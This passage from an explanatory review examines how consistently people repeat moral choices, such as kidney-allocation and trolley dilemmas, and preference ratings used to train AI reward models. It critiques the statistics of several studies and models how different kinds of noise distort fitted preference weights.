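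The two studies described patients by different features. In Study One, the patients differed in life gained, child dependents, past drinking and past serious crimes. In Study Two, they differed in life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, expected working hours after the transplant and obesity. Most comparisons paired random patients, but the same six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice in Study Two, so anyone who finished Study Two judged each of these pairs 20 times. The two patients in a pair switched sides at random and the order of the features varied, which made the repeats harder to recognize.

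Three of the six pairs had a fairly obvious answer. In the other three, each patient had real advantages. In one of these, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years, was underweight and could work 20 hours a week. Patient B would gain 20 years of life, had no dependents, had waited three years, was obese and could work 40 hours a week. The table shows the results for Study Two.

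| Repeated pair | Answers for the more popular patient | Average response stability |
|---|---|---|
| Clear 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Clear 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Clear 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Contested 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Contested 2 (the example above) | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Contested 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

Someone tossing a coin would average about 59% over 20 answers, so 86% is far above chance. People split almost evenly on the second contested pair, mostly because they disagreed with one another rather than because each was undecided.

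Boerstler and colleagues say in their abstract that people changed their answers to contested pairs around 10–18% of the time. That figure is the share of unusual answers, not the switch rate, and in their tables it ranges from 10% to 14%. The switch rate for the contested pairs in Study Two was about 20%, allowing for the spread between people. That is close to the rates for health states in Germany and for Spicer and colleagues' gambles, so people seem about as consistent on this moral question as on those choices.

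Individual people varied widely around these averages. On the second contested pair, 15 people gave the same answer every time, while four had a stability below 60%. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

### Why people changed their answers

Carelessness explains little of the switching. Half of any random answers to the clear pairs would have gone to the wrong patient. At most 1% of answers to those pairs were unusual, so people can have answered at random only about 2% of the time. That would account for about one percentage point of the 12–14% of unusual answers on the contested pairs. Participants in Study Two also had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window, and they changed it less than 2% of the time.

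The findings on switching apply only to the people and answers that stayed in the analysis. Study Two recruited 82 people and included the 52 who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers. Study One included 19 of its 30 recruits. Boerstler and colleagues also removed every session in which someone failed an attention check by giving the kidney to a patient who would lose years of life from it. People who drop out or fail such checks are probably less consistent than those who remain, so switching was probably more common in the full group.

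On each contested pair in Study Two, people took a median of eight seconds to give an answer that differed from their usual one and six seconds to give one that matched it. This difference would be expected if people changed their answers because the decision was hard. But the comparison doesn't account for the session, so the difference could also arise if people were slower in the first few sessions and had not yet settled on a view. The researchers also removed the slowest answers from the data, which may have removed some of the changed answers.

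The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either. The patients in the first clear pair differed on all five features, as did those in every contested pair, but 99% of answers to the clear pair were stable. Four of the five features favored the same patient in that pair.

People gave more stable answers when they saw a larger difference in value between the two patients. Boerstler and colleagues calculated this gap from the patients' scores under each person's fitted weights, after rescaling the weights to remove differences in noise. For the contested pairs in Study Two, the rank correlation between a person's gap and their stability was 0.54. Near ties therefore seem to cause many of the changed answers.

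This test is partly circular because the researchers fitted the weights to all of a person's answers, including those to the repeated pairs, which made up a fifth of the total in Study Two. Someone who kept switching on a pair would pull the fitted gap between the two patients towards zero, so the fitting itself produces part of the correlation.

The gap in scores is also an imperfect measure of a near tie. Boerstler and colleagues' regression across all six pairs predicts 86% stability for two patients with equal scores. If people valued the patients equally, their stability should be close to the coin tosser's 59%. A straight line may fit badly when the gap is small. The fitted scores also contain errors, and some people may follow a rule that a weighted sum doesn't capture, so two patients can have equal scores in the model when the person clearly prefers one of them.

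### A larger study with four kinds of people

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with more people and fewer sessions. Patients now differed on eight features, including the chance that the body would reject the kidney. People could take part in five sessions of 60 comparisons, about two days apart on average. Six pairs appeared twice in each session.

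Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 completed at least three valid sessions and were included in the results. Only 132 completed all five. Because the results leave out 71% of participants, they reflect unusually persistent people.

Depending on the pair, an average of 6% to 20% of a person's answers differed from their usual one. People were most stable on the two pairs in which seven of the eight features favored the same patient. They were less stable when the advantages were evenly divided, or when their own fitted weights put the two patients close together. The researchers fitted the weights only to the pairs that were not repeated, which removes the circularity in the earlier study. But they don't mention rescaling the weights, so someone who answers every question noisily will have small weights and small gaps throughout. The two studies have different weaknesses, but both found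 that answers were less stable near ties, which is more convincing than either result alone.

Keswani and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and measured how well the person's models from neighboring sessions agreed, after correcting for chance. They divided people into four groups by splitting at the median on both this measure and response stability.

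| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | Features used over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Few, and narrowing |
| Steady | Changing | 49 | More at first, then narrowing |
| Changing | Steady | 55 | Many, with no clear change |
| Changing | Changing | 153 | Many throughout |

A median split puts about half of the people in the "changing" category no matter how consistent they all are. The measure of model agreement is a sum over pairs of consecutive sessions, so someone who completed three sessions has two terms in the sum, compared with four for someone who completed five, and could look less stable for that reason alone. The researchers don't describe any adjustment for this.

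To measure how many features a person relied on, they calculated each feature's share of the total importance in that person's model and combined the shares into an entropy:

entropy = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + … + s₈ ln s₈)

The entropy is 0 if one feature decides everything and ln 8 (about 2.1) if all eight matter equally. It fell from session to session in both groups with steady answers, as people relied increasingly on their most important feature.

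Keswani and colleagues suggest that people may have grown tired and stopped reading everything, or may have worked out what mattered most to them. A third possibility is that their weights stayed the same and their answers became less noisy. A model fitted to 60 noisy answers will, by chance, give some importance to features that the person ignores. With less noise, it gives those features less importance, so the person seems to use fewer features.

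The same problem affects the evidence about the least stable group. Keswani and colleagues report that these people greatly changed how much weight they gave different features, with a correlation of 0.74 between the session number and the measure of change. But this measure adds up the squared changes since the first session, so it can never fall. It would rise even for someone with fixed weights, because the estimated weights would still vary a little between sessions.

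Some of the paper's wording contradicts its own formula and results. It defines response stability as the share of answers that deviate from the person's dominant answer, but the formula counts those that match it. Keswani and colleagues kept this wording in the version published in 2026. The 2025 text also calls the correlation between model stability and the time between sessions "positive", although it is −0.12 and the caption correctly calls it negative. The formula and the minus sign are consistent with the rest of the results.

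### How well models predicted each group

Keswani and colleagues also trained AI models to predict people's choices. One was a neural network that, like a reward model, gives each patient a score and predicts the choice from the difference between the two scores. For each person, they trained a separate network on 80% of the answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the group whose answers and models both changed than in the group where both were steady.

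The study also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on everyone's answers together, and the difference for this model was smaller, at 5 points. It made more errors than the individual networks in all four groups, because one model for everybody can't fit each person's priorities.

Much of the 16-point difference would arise even if every network had learned its person's weights perfectly. If someone departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, a model that has learned her weights and always predicts her usual answer will still be wrong 20% of the time. The researchers chose the groups partly by how often people departed from their usual answers, so they were bound to find higher error rates in the less stable groups.

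### Did people change their decision rule?

Both papers conclude that some people changed how they made decisions from one session to the next. Boerstler and colleagues base this conclusion on separate models trained on each person's answers in each session. They used the models to predict choices between the patients in every possible pair, and counted how often two models' predictions matched. They used random forests, which combine many decision trees, and logistic regression, which is close to the weighted sum used so far.

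For comparison, the researchers simulated someone who follows a strict rule without mistakes. In Study Two, this simulated person always chose the patient who had waited longer, broke ties by the number of dependents, and broke any remaining ties by the other features in a fixed order. The researchers also compared models of different people.

| Models compared | Study One: random forest (logistic) | Study Two: random forest (logistic) |
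|---|---|---|
| Same simulated rule-follower, different sessions | 88% (90%) | 89% (89%) |
| Same real person, different sessions | 81% (85%) | 80% (83%) |
| Different real people | 75% (80%) | 73% (78%) |

Even for the perfect rule-follower, the models made different predictions in more than a tenth of cases, because 60 answers aren't enough to determine a rule exactly. The models for real people differed more often, which Boerstler and colleagues take as evidence that people changed their rule.

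The perfect rule-follower is the wrong baseline for this conclusion, because a person with fixed weights who answers with some noise will also fall below it. The noise affects the fitted model differently in each session. In the extreme case, someone who answers every question by tossing a coin has no rule to change, but her models will agree only about half the time.

A rough calculation suggests that ordinary noise in people's answers could explain much of the shortfall, and perhaps all of it. The calculation assumes a person with fixed weights on five features who answers 60 random comparisons per session, and a logistic model fitted to each session using all five features of each patient. If she departs from her usual answer 10% of the time, her models will agree in about 87% of cases, and if she does so 20% of the time, in about 80%. The observed 83% lies between the two. The calculation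 uses a large-sample approximation, which probably makes the models look too stable, since 60 answers is a small sample for that many weights. A better baseline would be to simulate, for each participant, a person with fixed weights and as much noise as that participant showed on the repeated pairs.

Boerstler and colleagues were also surprised that people agreed with themselves only about five or six percentage points more than with other people. The gap would probably have been wider if they had trained every model on a single session. They did this only when comparing a person with themselves. When comparing different people, they trained each model on all of a person's sessions, up to 600 answers. Models trained on a single session contain more error, which lowers people's measured agreement with themselves.

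Trends over time are better evidence of real change, because constant noise doesn't produce them. In Keswani and colleagues' data, models from sessions further apart agreed less, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Networks trained on one session and tested on later ones also made more errors over time for the least stable group in three of four cases. The increase was small. In their regression, the error rate of networks trained on the first session rose by at most about 4 percentage points between the 10th later question and the 240th. Some people's weights probably drifted over the two weeks, although a gradual increase in noise could have had the same effect.

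The repeated pairs would allow a more direct test, because each appeared twice per session in the larger study and in Study Two. If people change their rule between sessions, their two answers within a session should match more often than answers from different sessions. Constant noise alone should produce no such difference. People might also repeat an answer they remember giving earlier in the session, so a difference would not prove that their rule had changed. Neither paper reports this comparison, but other researchers could make it with the data Keswani and colleagues have published.

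### How people explain these choices

People may also follow rules that a weighted sum describes badly. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States and asked them to explain their choices. Each person judged three pairs of patients. In one pair, two features that the person had called relevant favored different patients. The other two pairs came from Boerstler and colleagues' study, where many people had changed their answers. The interviewees split 14 to 6 on one of those two pairs and 12 to 8 on the other.

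Many interviewees began by discarding information. One ignored a two-year difference in waiting time because it seemed small, and considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. Others thought that time on the waiting list mattered only after about five years, when the risk of dying on dialysis becomes serious. Half of the interviewees used a threshold like this or changed the scale of a feature in some other way.

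When the remaining features favored different patients, some people chose based on just one of them. Others gave each patient points for every advantage and compared the totals. Afterwards, many said that assigning weights best described what they had done or tried to do, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much.

People who use these methods can change their answers for several reasons. Someone who ignores small differences has to decide each time what counts as small, and a two-year wait may seem negligible one day but not another. Someone who gives patients points may end up with a tie. Some interviewees wanted more information about the patients and said it might change their decision. A person who fills in missing details with different assumptions on different days could answer differently even if her values stayed the same.

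A fixed rule with thresholds can also make a person's models look unstable. If only the first dependent matters to her, the fitted weight on dependents will depend on whether that session's random pairs mostly compared patients with no dependents to patients with one, or patients with one to patients with two. Her models would differ from session to session even if she applied the same rule every time.

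Four of the 20 people changed their opinions during the interview. One had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, then used them in a difficult comparison as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments. But the interview may have encouraged second thoughts that people would not have in a survey. Boerstler and colleagues' participants typically spent six or seven seconds on a contested pair, which leaves little time to think of a new reason.

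People's accounts of their priorities can also differ from their choices. In the larger survey, those who completed all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. These ratings differed most from the fitted models among people with steady answers, who relied on few features but still described others as important.

### Changed answers to trolley-style dilemmas

A changed answer may reflect a new reason or noise, and asking a third time can help tell them apart. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) presented six dilemmas in which someone could cause one death to save several people. In one, a surgeon could kill a healthy patient to provide organs for five others. Participants rated on a seven-point scale, with "neither" in the middle, whether the person should act. They answered the same questions three times, six to eight days apart.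 After excluding people who failed attention checks, the researchers analyzed answers from 288 people for the first two rounds and 241 for the third.

Between the first two rounds, an average of 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse, ranging from 8% for the surgeon dilemma to 20% for one about diverting poisonous gas. About 11% more moved onto or off the midpoint. Most people who reversed a judgment reversed only one or two, and 46% reversed none, so a few erratic people can't explain the result.

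Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong then looked for signs that people had changed their minds for a reason, expecting such changes to last. People who had reversed a judgment between the first two rounds were more likely to reverse one again between the second and third, so the researchers concluded that the changes did not generally persist.

That conclusion goes further than their result. They compared people who had changed their answers with people who hadn't, which doesn't show what share of the changes were later undone. That share would help distinguish noise from lasting changes of mind. Suppose someone answers "should" with a fixed probability p each time, independently of her other answers. She is equally likely to answer "should" then "should not" as the other way around. Her third answer matches her first with probability p if the first was "should" and 1 − p if it was "should not",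 which averages 50% whatever p is. We would therefore expect half of all changes to be undone on the third asking if they were pure noise, and none if they were lasting changes of mind.

The reported odds ratio for reversing again is about 5. Combined with overall reversal rates of 14% and 12%, this suggests that people undid roughly a third of the reversals. If so, about two-thirds of the reversals were noise and the rest lasted at least another week. The estimate is crude, because the odds ratio comes from a model that also adjusts for differences between people and dilemmas, but it is consistent with some real changes of mind.

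Participants' reports don't identify the lasting changes well. About 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it with someone. They accounted for 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds, barely more than their share of the sample. For many of the lasting changes, people may therefore have had no reason they could remember, or may not have noticed that their answer had changed.

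Applying these results to kidney allocation requires some caution. In the dilemmas, people decide whether to intervene at all, while someone choosing between two kidney patients has to help one of them. Boerstler and colleagues cite evidence that people use different mental processes for the two kinds of decision.

### Which answer should count

Suppose someone gives the kidney to patient A on Monday and to patient B on Thursday. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that two incompatible moral judgments about the same case can't both be correct. If nothing distinguishes the circumstances in which she made them, she has no good reason to trust one over the other. They compare this to a disagreement between two equally competent people, except that both judgments come from the same person.

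Boerstler and colleagues point out that a respondent who chooses patient A once and patient B once may still have a stable view, if she considers the two equally deserving and the survey didn't let her say so. In that case neither answer should replace the other, because the two together show her view better than either does alone. But it matters to the patients whether a passing mood decides who gets the kidney. Boerstler and colleagues therefore think that 80–90% stability may be good enough for some purposes but not for decisions this serious.

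Keswani and colleagues also ask whether an AI system that learns from people's moral choices should follow the earlier preference, the later one, some combination or neither. They argue that it should follow a change when the person has reflected and adopted new values, but ignore a change caused by fatigue or wandering attention. They add that people will have less reason to trust a system that misses their legitimate changes of mind.

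When people narrowed their attention to fewer features, it is hard to tell which of their answers to rely on. If they were tired, their early answers are better evidence of what they value, because they gave those while still considering all the information. If they were working out what mattered to them, their later answers are better evidence. For people whose answers kept changing, Keswani and colleagues suggest that the preferences may not have formed yet, in which case researchers should ask more questions and rely on later answers. But these people may instead prefer to weigh every case in detail. A system could then follow their current preferences while pointing out where they had contradicted themselves.

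When a person answers the same comparison differently on two days, the dates alone don't show which answer is more considered. She may have learned something before the later answer, or she may just have been bored by then. People are often still getting used to the task when they give their earliest answers. If two answers differ only because of noise, choosing one by date discards half of the evidence.

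Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't settle the matter, even when people repeat them over two weeks, because the data don't include people's reasons. They recommend asking for those reasons. A researcher could, for example, show someone her two conflicting answers and ask which she now endorses and why. If she says she overlooked patient B's dependents on Monday, Thursday's answer is more likely to reflect her view. If she says she can't choose between them, the researcher learns that she considers the case a tie. Her explanation isn't conclusive, because people can invent reasons after the fact, and the interviews suggest that explaining a choice can change a person's mind.

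## Repeated judgements of AI systems' answers

Annotators compare AI answers to train a reward model. Each choice raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, so an annotator who chose differently the next day would push the scores the other way. Developers seldom learn whether an annotator would choose differently because, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, the same person rarely judges the same output twice.

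### Agreement with other people and with oneself

Developers more often measure agreement between annotators, which *Counting on Consensus* (2026) describes as the extent to which several people give the same labels to the same items. Such agreement can be a poor guide to whether each person would give the same answer again. If everyone in a large group chooses between answers A and B by tossing a coin, two people picked at random will agree about half the time. They will also agree about half the time if half the group always prefers A and the other half always prefers B, even though nobody ever changes her answer.

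If each person chooses A with her own fixed probability p, and all answers are independent, the two kinds of agreement on a single comparison are related by a simple formula:

agreement with oneself = agreement with others + 2 × (variance of p across people)

If annotators mostly agree with each other, they must also mostly give the same answers when asked again. If they often disagree, they may be inconsistent, or they may hold stable but different views. The only way to tell is to ask the same people the same questions again.

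People can disagree even when each of them is consistent. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), five annotators judged whether 30 outputs stayed within the scope of the task. One annotator marked a single output as below target and another marked 13, mainly because they interpreted the criterion differently. Each could have applied her own interpretation consistently, so the paper's separate measure of self-agreement, based on five repeated questions, is useful. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) also measures both for translations: how far apart one person's two ratings of a translation are, and how far apart two people's ratings are.

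### Similar prompts, different ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing data sets, which contain ratings instead of pairwise choices. One comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people held conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each person's opening message, and the model with the highest rating then gave two answers to each later message. People rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it to them.

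The other data set comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompts were requests that someone might type to an AI system, but the data set contains no AI answers.

To find similar prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues used a model that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, then measured how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points.

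| Data set | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% |

They chose 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences between a person's scores, and they argue that a gap this large is more than ordinary noise. But if the differences follow a bell curve around zero, about 32% of them will exceed one standard deviation in either direction.

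The PRISM figure also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. With the same similarity threshold of 0.9, the robustness appendix reports 43,933 similar pairs, 54.9% of them inconsistent. The paper doesn't explain why this set is so much larger than the 683 pairs in the main text. The larger set probably includes different answers to the same prompt, which people should rate differently. Four answers to an opening message make six pairs, so PRISM's 8,011 conversations could supply about 48,000 such pairs. Including them would also explain why the share of inconsistent pairs stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical.

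The smaller set has the same problem. The two answers differed in 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs. They were identical in the other 65, and 44 of those pairs also came from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many pairs of identical answers received similar scores, so we can't calculate how often people changed their rating of the same answer.

Even the 44 closest matches may not all be repeats over time. For each message after the first, PRISM participants rated two answers from the same model, and the two could be identical. Some of the matching answers may therefore have appeared side by side. In one example, a person gave scores of 100 and 50 to identical replies to a thank-you message. The replies mention the person's investments, so they are unlikely to have come from two separate conversations. Someone who gives different scores to identical answers on one screen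 might have moved only one of the sliders, rather than changed her mind between occasions.

In PluriHarms, the 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of these pairs. For example, one prompt asked how to win the trust of children under 12 online and the other asked the same about teenagers. In these four pairs, 106 observations differed by more than 15 points in the direction the researchers expected. These make up 44% of the 240 "inconsistent" observations, although a later analysis in the same paper classes them as consistent.

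The other three pairs are a better test because the researchers considered the two prompts in each pair equivalent. People's scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these observations. The share was 5% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, which almost everyone rated as harmless. It was 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, although their average ratings were almost the same (48 and 49). Some people therefore rated the first question higher and others the second, much as they would if their answers were noisy.

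For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the share was 24%, but the average also fell from 80 to 65. One asked how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asked how to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. The researchers attribute the difference to surface wording. Some people may instead have thought the first request showed a clearer intent to cause harm.

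### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 closest PRISM matches into four categories, which they think developers should treat differently.

| Category | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
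| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words, rated 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person, rated 63 and 85 | Use for training |

The researchers looked only at inconsistent pairs, so all 44 cases had scores at least 15 points apart. The 57% is therefore the share of non-attitudes among inconsistent pairs, not among all annotations, and the researchers say they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are overall. The 25 non-attitudes would be about 3% of all repeated ratings if the 44 cases were 5% of them, and 28% if the 44 cases were half. The method would also miss a person who has no opinion about greetings but gives every greeting an 80.

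All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, as were seven of the eight factual ones. The researchers treat this pattern as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but they used content type to assign the categories, so a strong relationship between the two was almost guaranteed.

The results also give little support to the paper's broader claim that these failures are common in judgments about values. Converse found non-attitudes in people's answers about political issues, but only four of the 44 cases here involved values, and none of those was classed as a non-attitude. The researchers classed three as constructed preferences and one as genuine. The evidence for non-attitudes in AI feedback therefore comes mostly from exchanges like "Hello", where a wrong rating probably matters less than it would on abortion or medical advice.

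The category of constructed preferences is more relevant to values. A neutral reply about a controversial celebrity can seem balanced or evasive, and someone could plausibly notice one quality on one occasion and the other on the next. The scores don't show that this happened, because someone with a steady view who moved the slider carelessly could also have produced 87 and 54. The participants didn't explain their ratings of these replies, so the researchers had to infer what they were thinking.

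### Strict annotators and the flipped verdicts

According to the abstract, filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This result uses a different measure of inconsistency, which doesn't require repeated or even closely similar prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. They then compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts of the same size:

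inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / average variance in random sets

The ratio counts any variation within a theme as inconsistency. But Li and colleagues included prompts at 11 levels of harm, from benign to unambiguously harmful, so an attentive person should rate them differently.

Suppose a survey contains five prompts about self-harm and five harmless prompts that everyone rates 0. A strict annotator rates the self-harm prompts 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100, while a lenient one rates them 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100. The strict annotator's ratio for this theme is 0.03 and the lenient annotator's is 1.17, even if each would repeat their own ratings exactly the next day. The strict annotator's ratio is low because ratings near the top of the scale have little room to vary.

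This may explain much of the reported link between inconsistency and leniency. The half of annotators with lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, and the correlation between the ratio and the average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are systematically more permissive. The same figures could arise if some people are strict, others are lenient, and all are perfectly consistent.

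Filtering out half of the annotators shifts the overall average rating by about 6.6 points. The abstract gives the shift as more than 13 points, but 13.2 is the difference between the average ratings of the two halves, and removing one half moves the overall average by only half that much.

The researchers counted flipped verdicts by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and taking the majority's view, with a rating of 50 as the dividing line. Compared with draws from all the annotators, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which may be where the 18.6% comes from, but the paper doesn't show the calculation.

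Removing half of the annotators at random would also flip some verdicts, especially since Li and colleagues chose many borderline prompts. Without a comparison to random removal, it isn't clear how many of the 17 flips are related to inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

### When three choices out of four are enough

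Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing answer A in 75% of contexts can be a usable weak preference if the variation reflects considerations that the person cares about, as it does in constructed preferences. They don't extend this to non-attitudes or to answers that depend on wording and order.

The order in which answers are shown illustrates why the distinction matters. Suppose one annotator chooses A 75% of the time wherever it appears, and another chooses it 95% of the time when it is on the left and 55% of the time when it is on the right. Both average 75% if the sides are random, but the second annotator's preference for A is partly a preference for the left. A reward model can distinguish the two annotators only if it includes position. The example therefore supports recording the order of the answers, but it doesn't justify abandoning random utility models.

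Ghafouri and colleagues anticipate that reply. They accept that more detailed noise models exist, but argue that no single one can replace the four categories, because developers should leave out answers with no opinion behind them but keep answers that depend on the framing. They add that inconsistency tends towards leniency, which standard models don't predict. The first argument is reasonable if developers can identify the categories reliably, but the 44 cases don't establish that they can. The second depends on the inconsistency ratio and has the same weakness.

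### Pairwise judgments repeated after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is a more direct test, because people judged the same pairs of AI answers twice. The study was about whether people like it when an AI system uses what it remembers about them. Each participant supplied questions from their own ChatGPT history and compared two answers to each question, one written with access to their personal information and one without. They could say that either answer was much better or slightly better, or that the two were about the same.

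Ten of the participants returned three days later and judged some of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| Original answer | Pairs judged again | Same side chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 46 | 34 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 29 | 17 (58.6%) |
| Total | 75 | 51 (68.0%) |

This fits the evidence from kidney patients and gambles, where people changed their answers more often when the options were close in value. But the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from about −7 to 37 percentage points. The interval would probably be wider if it accounted for all the answers coming from only ten people.

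Letting people call two answers "about the same" also affects the comparison with other studies. Someone who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as having changed sides, even if her view changed only a little. In the study's main data, 18% of judgments were ties. If people had answered at random in those proportions the second time, they would have chosen the same side about 41% of the time, so 58.6% is further above chance than it looks.

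The researchers had selected pairs of answers that differed substantially, so near-identical answers can't explain the changes. People may have found it hard to weigh the differences. For example, an answer that uses someone's job and hobbies might seem helpful one day and intrusive another.

Because agreement on slight preferences was low, the researchers tested their reward model only on pairs where someone had called one answer much better. The model predicted 72.8% of those choices, compared with 59.6% for a language model asked to judge the answers directly. As with the kidney choices, even a model that knew everyone's usual choice would make some mistakes. With 73.9% agreement, it would be right between 74% and 85% of the time if none of the changed answers were ties. The lower figure applies if some people never change their answers and the rest guess, and the higher one if everyone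 is equally consistent.

### Other measurements of self-agreement

Few other recent studies report how often annotators agree with themselves, and most of those that do tested very few people. *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional intelligence in language models, had annotators predict how other people had judged their own conversations with an AI system. One of the conversations was an annotator's own, and that annotator had to reproduce their judgments weeks after making them. They matched 60.0% of their pairwise judgments and 80.5% of their binary ones. On the six conversations that weren't theirs, they averaged 63.6% and 73.4%. This person was no better at reproducing their own pairwise judgments than at predicting other people's, though a single conversation is very little evidence.

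In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated some of the same images again after six months. The two sets of ratings agreed moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.54 (a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses). Most of the changed ratings moved by only one step on the scale, but a pairwise comparison could still flip if the two images had been one step apart.

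People seem to be more consistent when they describe answers than when they say which they prefer. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators judged how similar two AI answers were, then judged some pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. The paper reports that their judgements were highly stable. The annotators agreed with one another less about whether two answers had the same meaning than whether they had the same form.

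*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes using self-agreement to monitor annotators and to help set their pay. The developer shows an annotator some samples twice and checks how often the two labels match. Unlike a comparison with other people's labels, this doesn't penalize annotators for unusual tastes. But an annotator whose pay depends on consistency has a reason to adopt an easily repeated rule, such as always choosing the longer answer.

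## How each kind of inconsistency changes the learned weights

The effect of inconsistency on the fitted weights depends on why a person's answers change, as well as how often. To compare the causes, take the person from the first section, who gives a weight of 2 to each decade of life and 1 to each dependent child. Suppose half of her questions compare kidney patients who differ only by one decade, and the other half compare patients who differ only by one child. Suppose also that she answers enough questions to make sampling error negligible.

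She picks the patient with the extra decade 88.1% of the time and the patient with the extra child 73.1% of the time. The log-odds of these percentages equal her weights. Each kind of inconsistency changes the percentages differently, and the log-odds of the changed percentages are the distorted weights.

### What the software finds when the model is wrong

This shortcut follows from a theorem by Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They prove that fitting a logit model amounts to looking for the choice probabilities closest to the real ones, even if people don't follow the model. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If people choose A with probability p and the model gives q, the divergence for that comparison is:

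p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is zero if q equals p and grows as the difference between them grows. The best-fitting weights minimize its average over all comparisons, with each comparison counted as often as it appears in the data.

In the survey with two kinds of question, the average can reach zero because there are two weights to match two percentages. If a researcher asks more kinds of question, there may be no weights that match every percentage. The learned weights are then a compromise that depends on which questions she asked most.

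### Noise of the kind the model assumes

Doubling the person's noise halves both weights, to 1 and 0.5, so a decade is still worth two children.

If her noise instead falls to a tenth of its original level, the weights rise to 20 and 10, and she passes over the patient with the extra child only about once in 22,000 answers. A real survey would probably record no such answer, and without occasional answers against her preference, the fitted weights can grow without limit.

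Questions that trade one feature against the other can provide some of the information about the weights that noise provides. Without noise, this person would choose two extra decades over three extra children (4 against 3) and three extra children over one extra decade (3 against 2). A decade must then be worth between 1.5 and 3 children. More questions would narrow this range, but the overall size of the weights would remain unknown.

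A similar problem arises when researchers learn from people's actions instead of their answers. Skalse and Abate prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that perfectly optimal behavior doesn't reveal how a person ranks all her options, because she only shows what she considers best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) extends this to people who are still learning to act well. Even if their mistakes become negligible on average, an observer can learn their full preferences only if they give some indication of how they rank the inferior options.

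Noise of the kind the fitted model assumes mostly increases the amount of data needed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 simulated labels from the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. The scaling trend under study persisted, though with a slightly looser fit. The paper's theory predicts the same trend with noisy labels, but only after more comparisons.

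### Careless answers

Suppose the person answers 20% of the questions by tossing a coin and the rest as before. She now picks the extra decade 0.8 × 88.1% + 10% = 80.5% of the time and the extra child 68.5% of the time. The fitted weights are 1.42 and 0.78.

Unlike ordinary noise, lapses shrink large weights more than small ones. If lapses alone make someone pick the wrong patient in 10% of answers, they can pick the right one at most 90% of the time, so no fitted weight can exceed ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

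| True weight | Fitted weight, 2% coin tosses | Fitted weight, 20% coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
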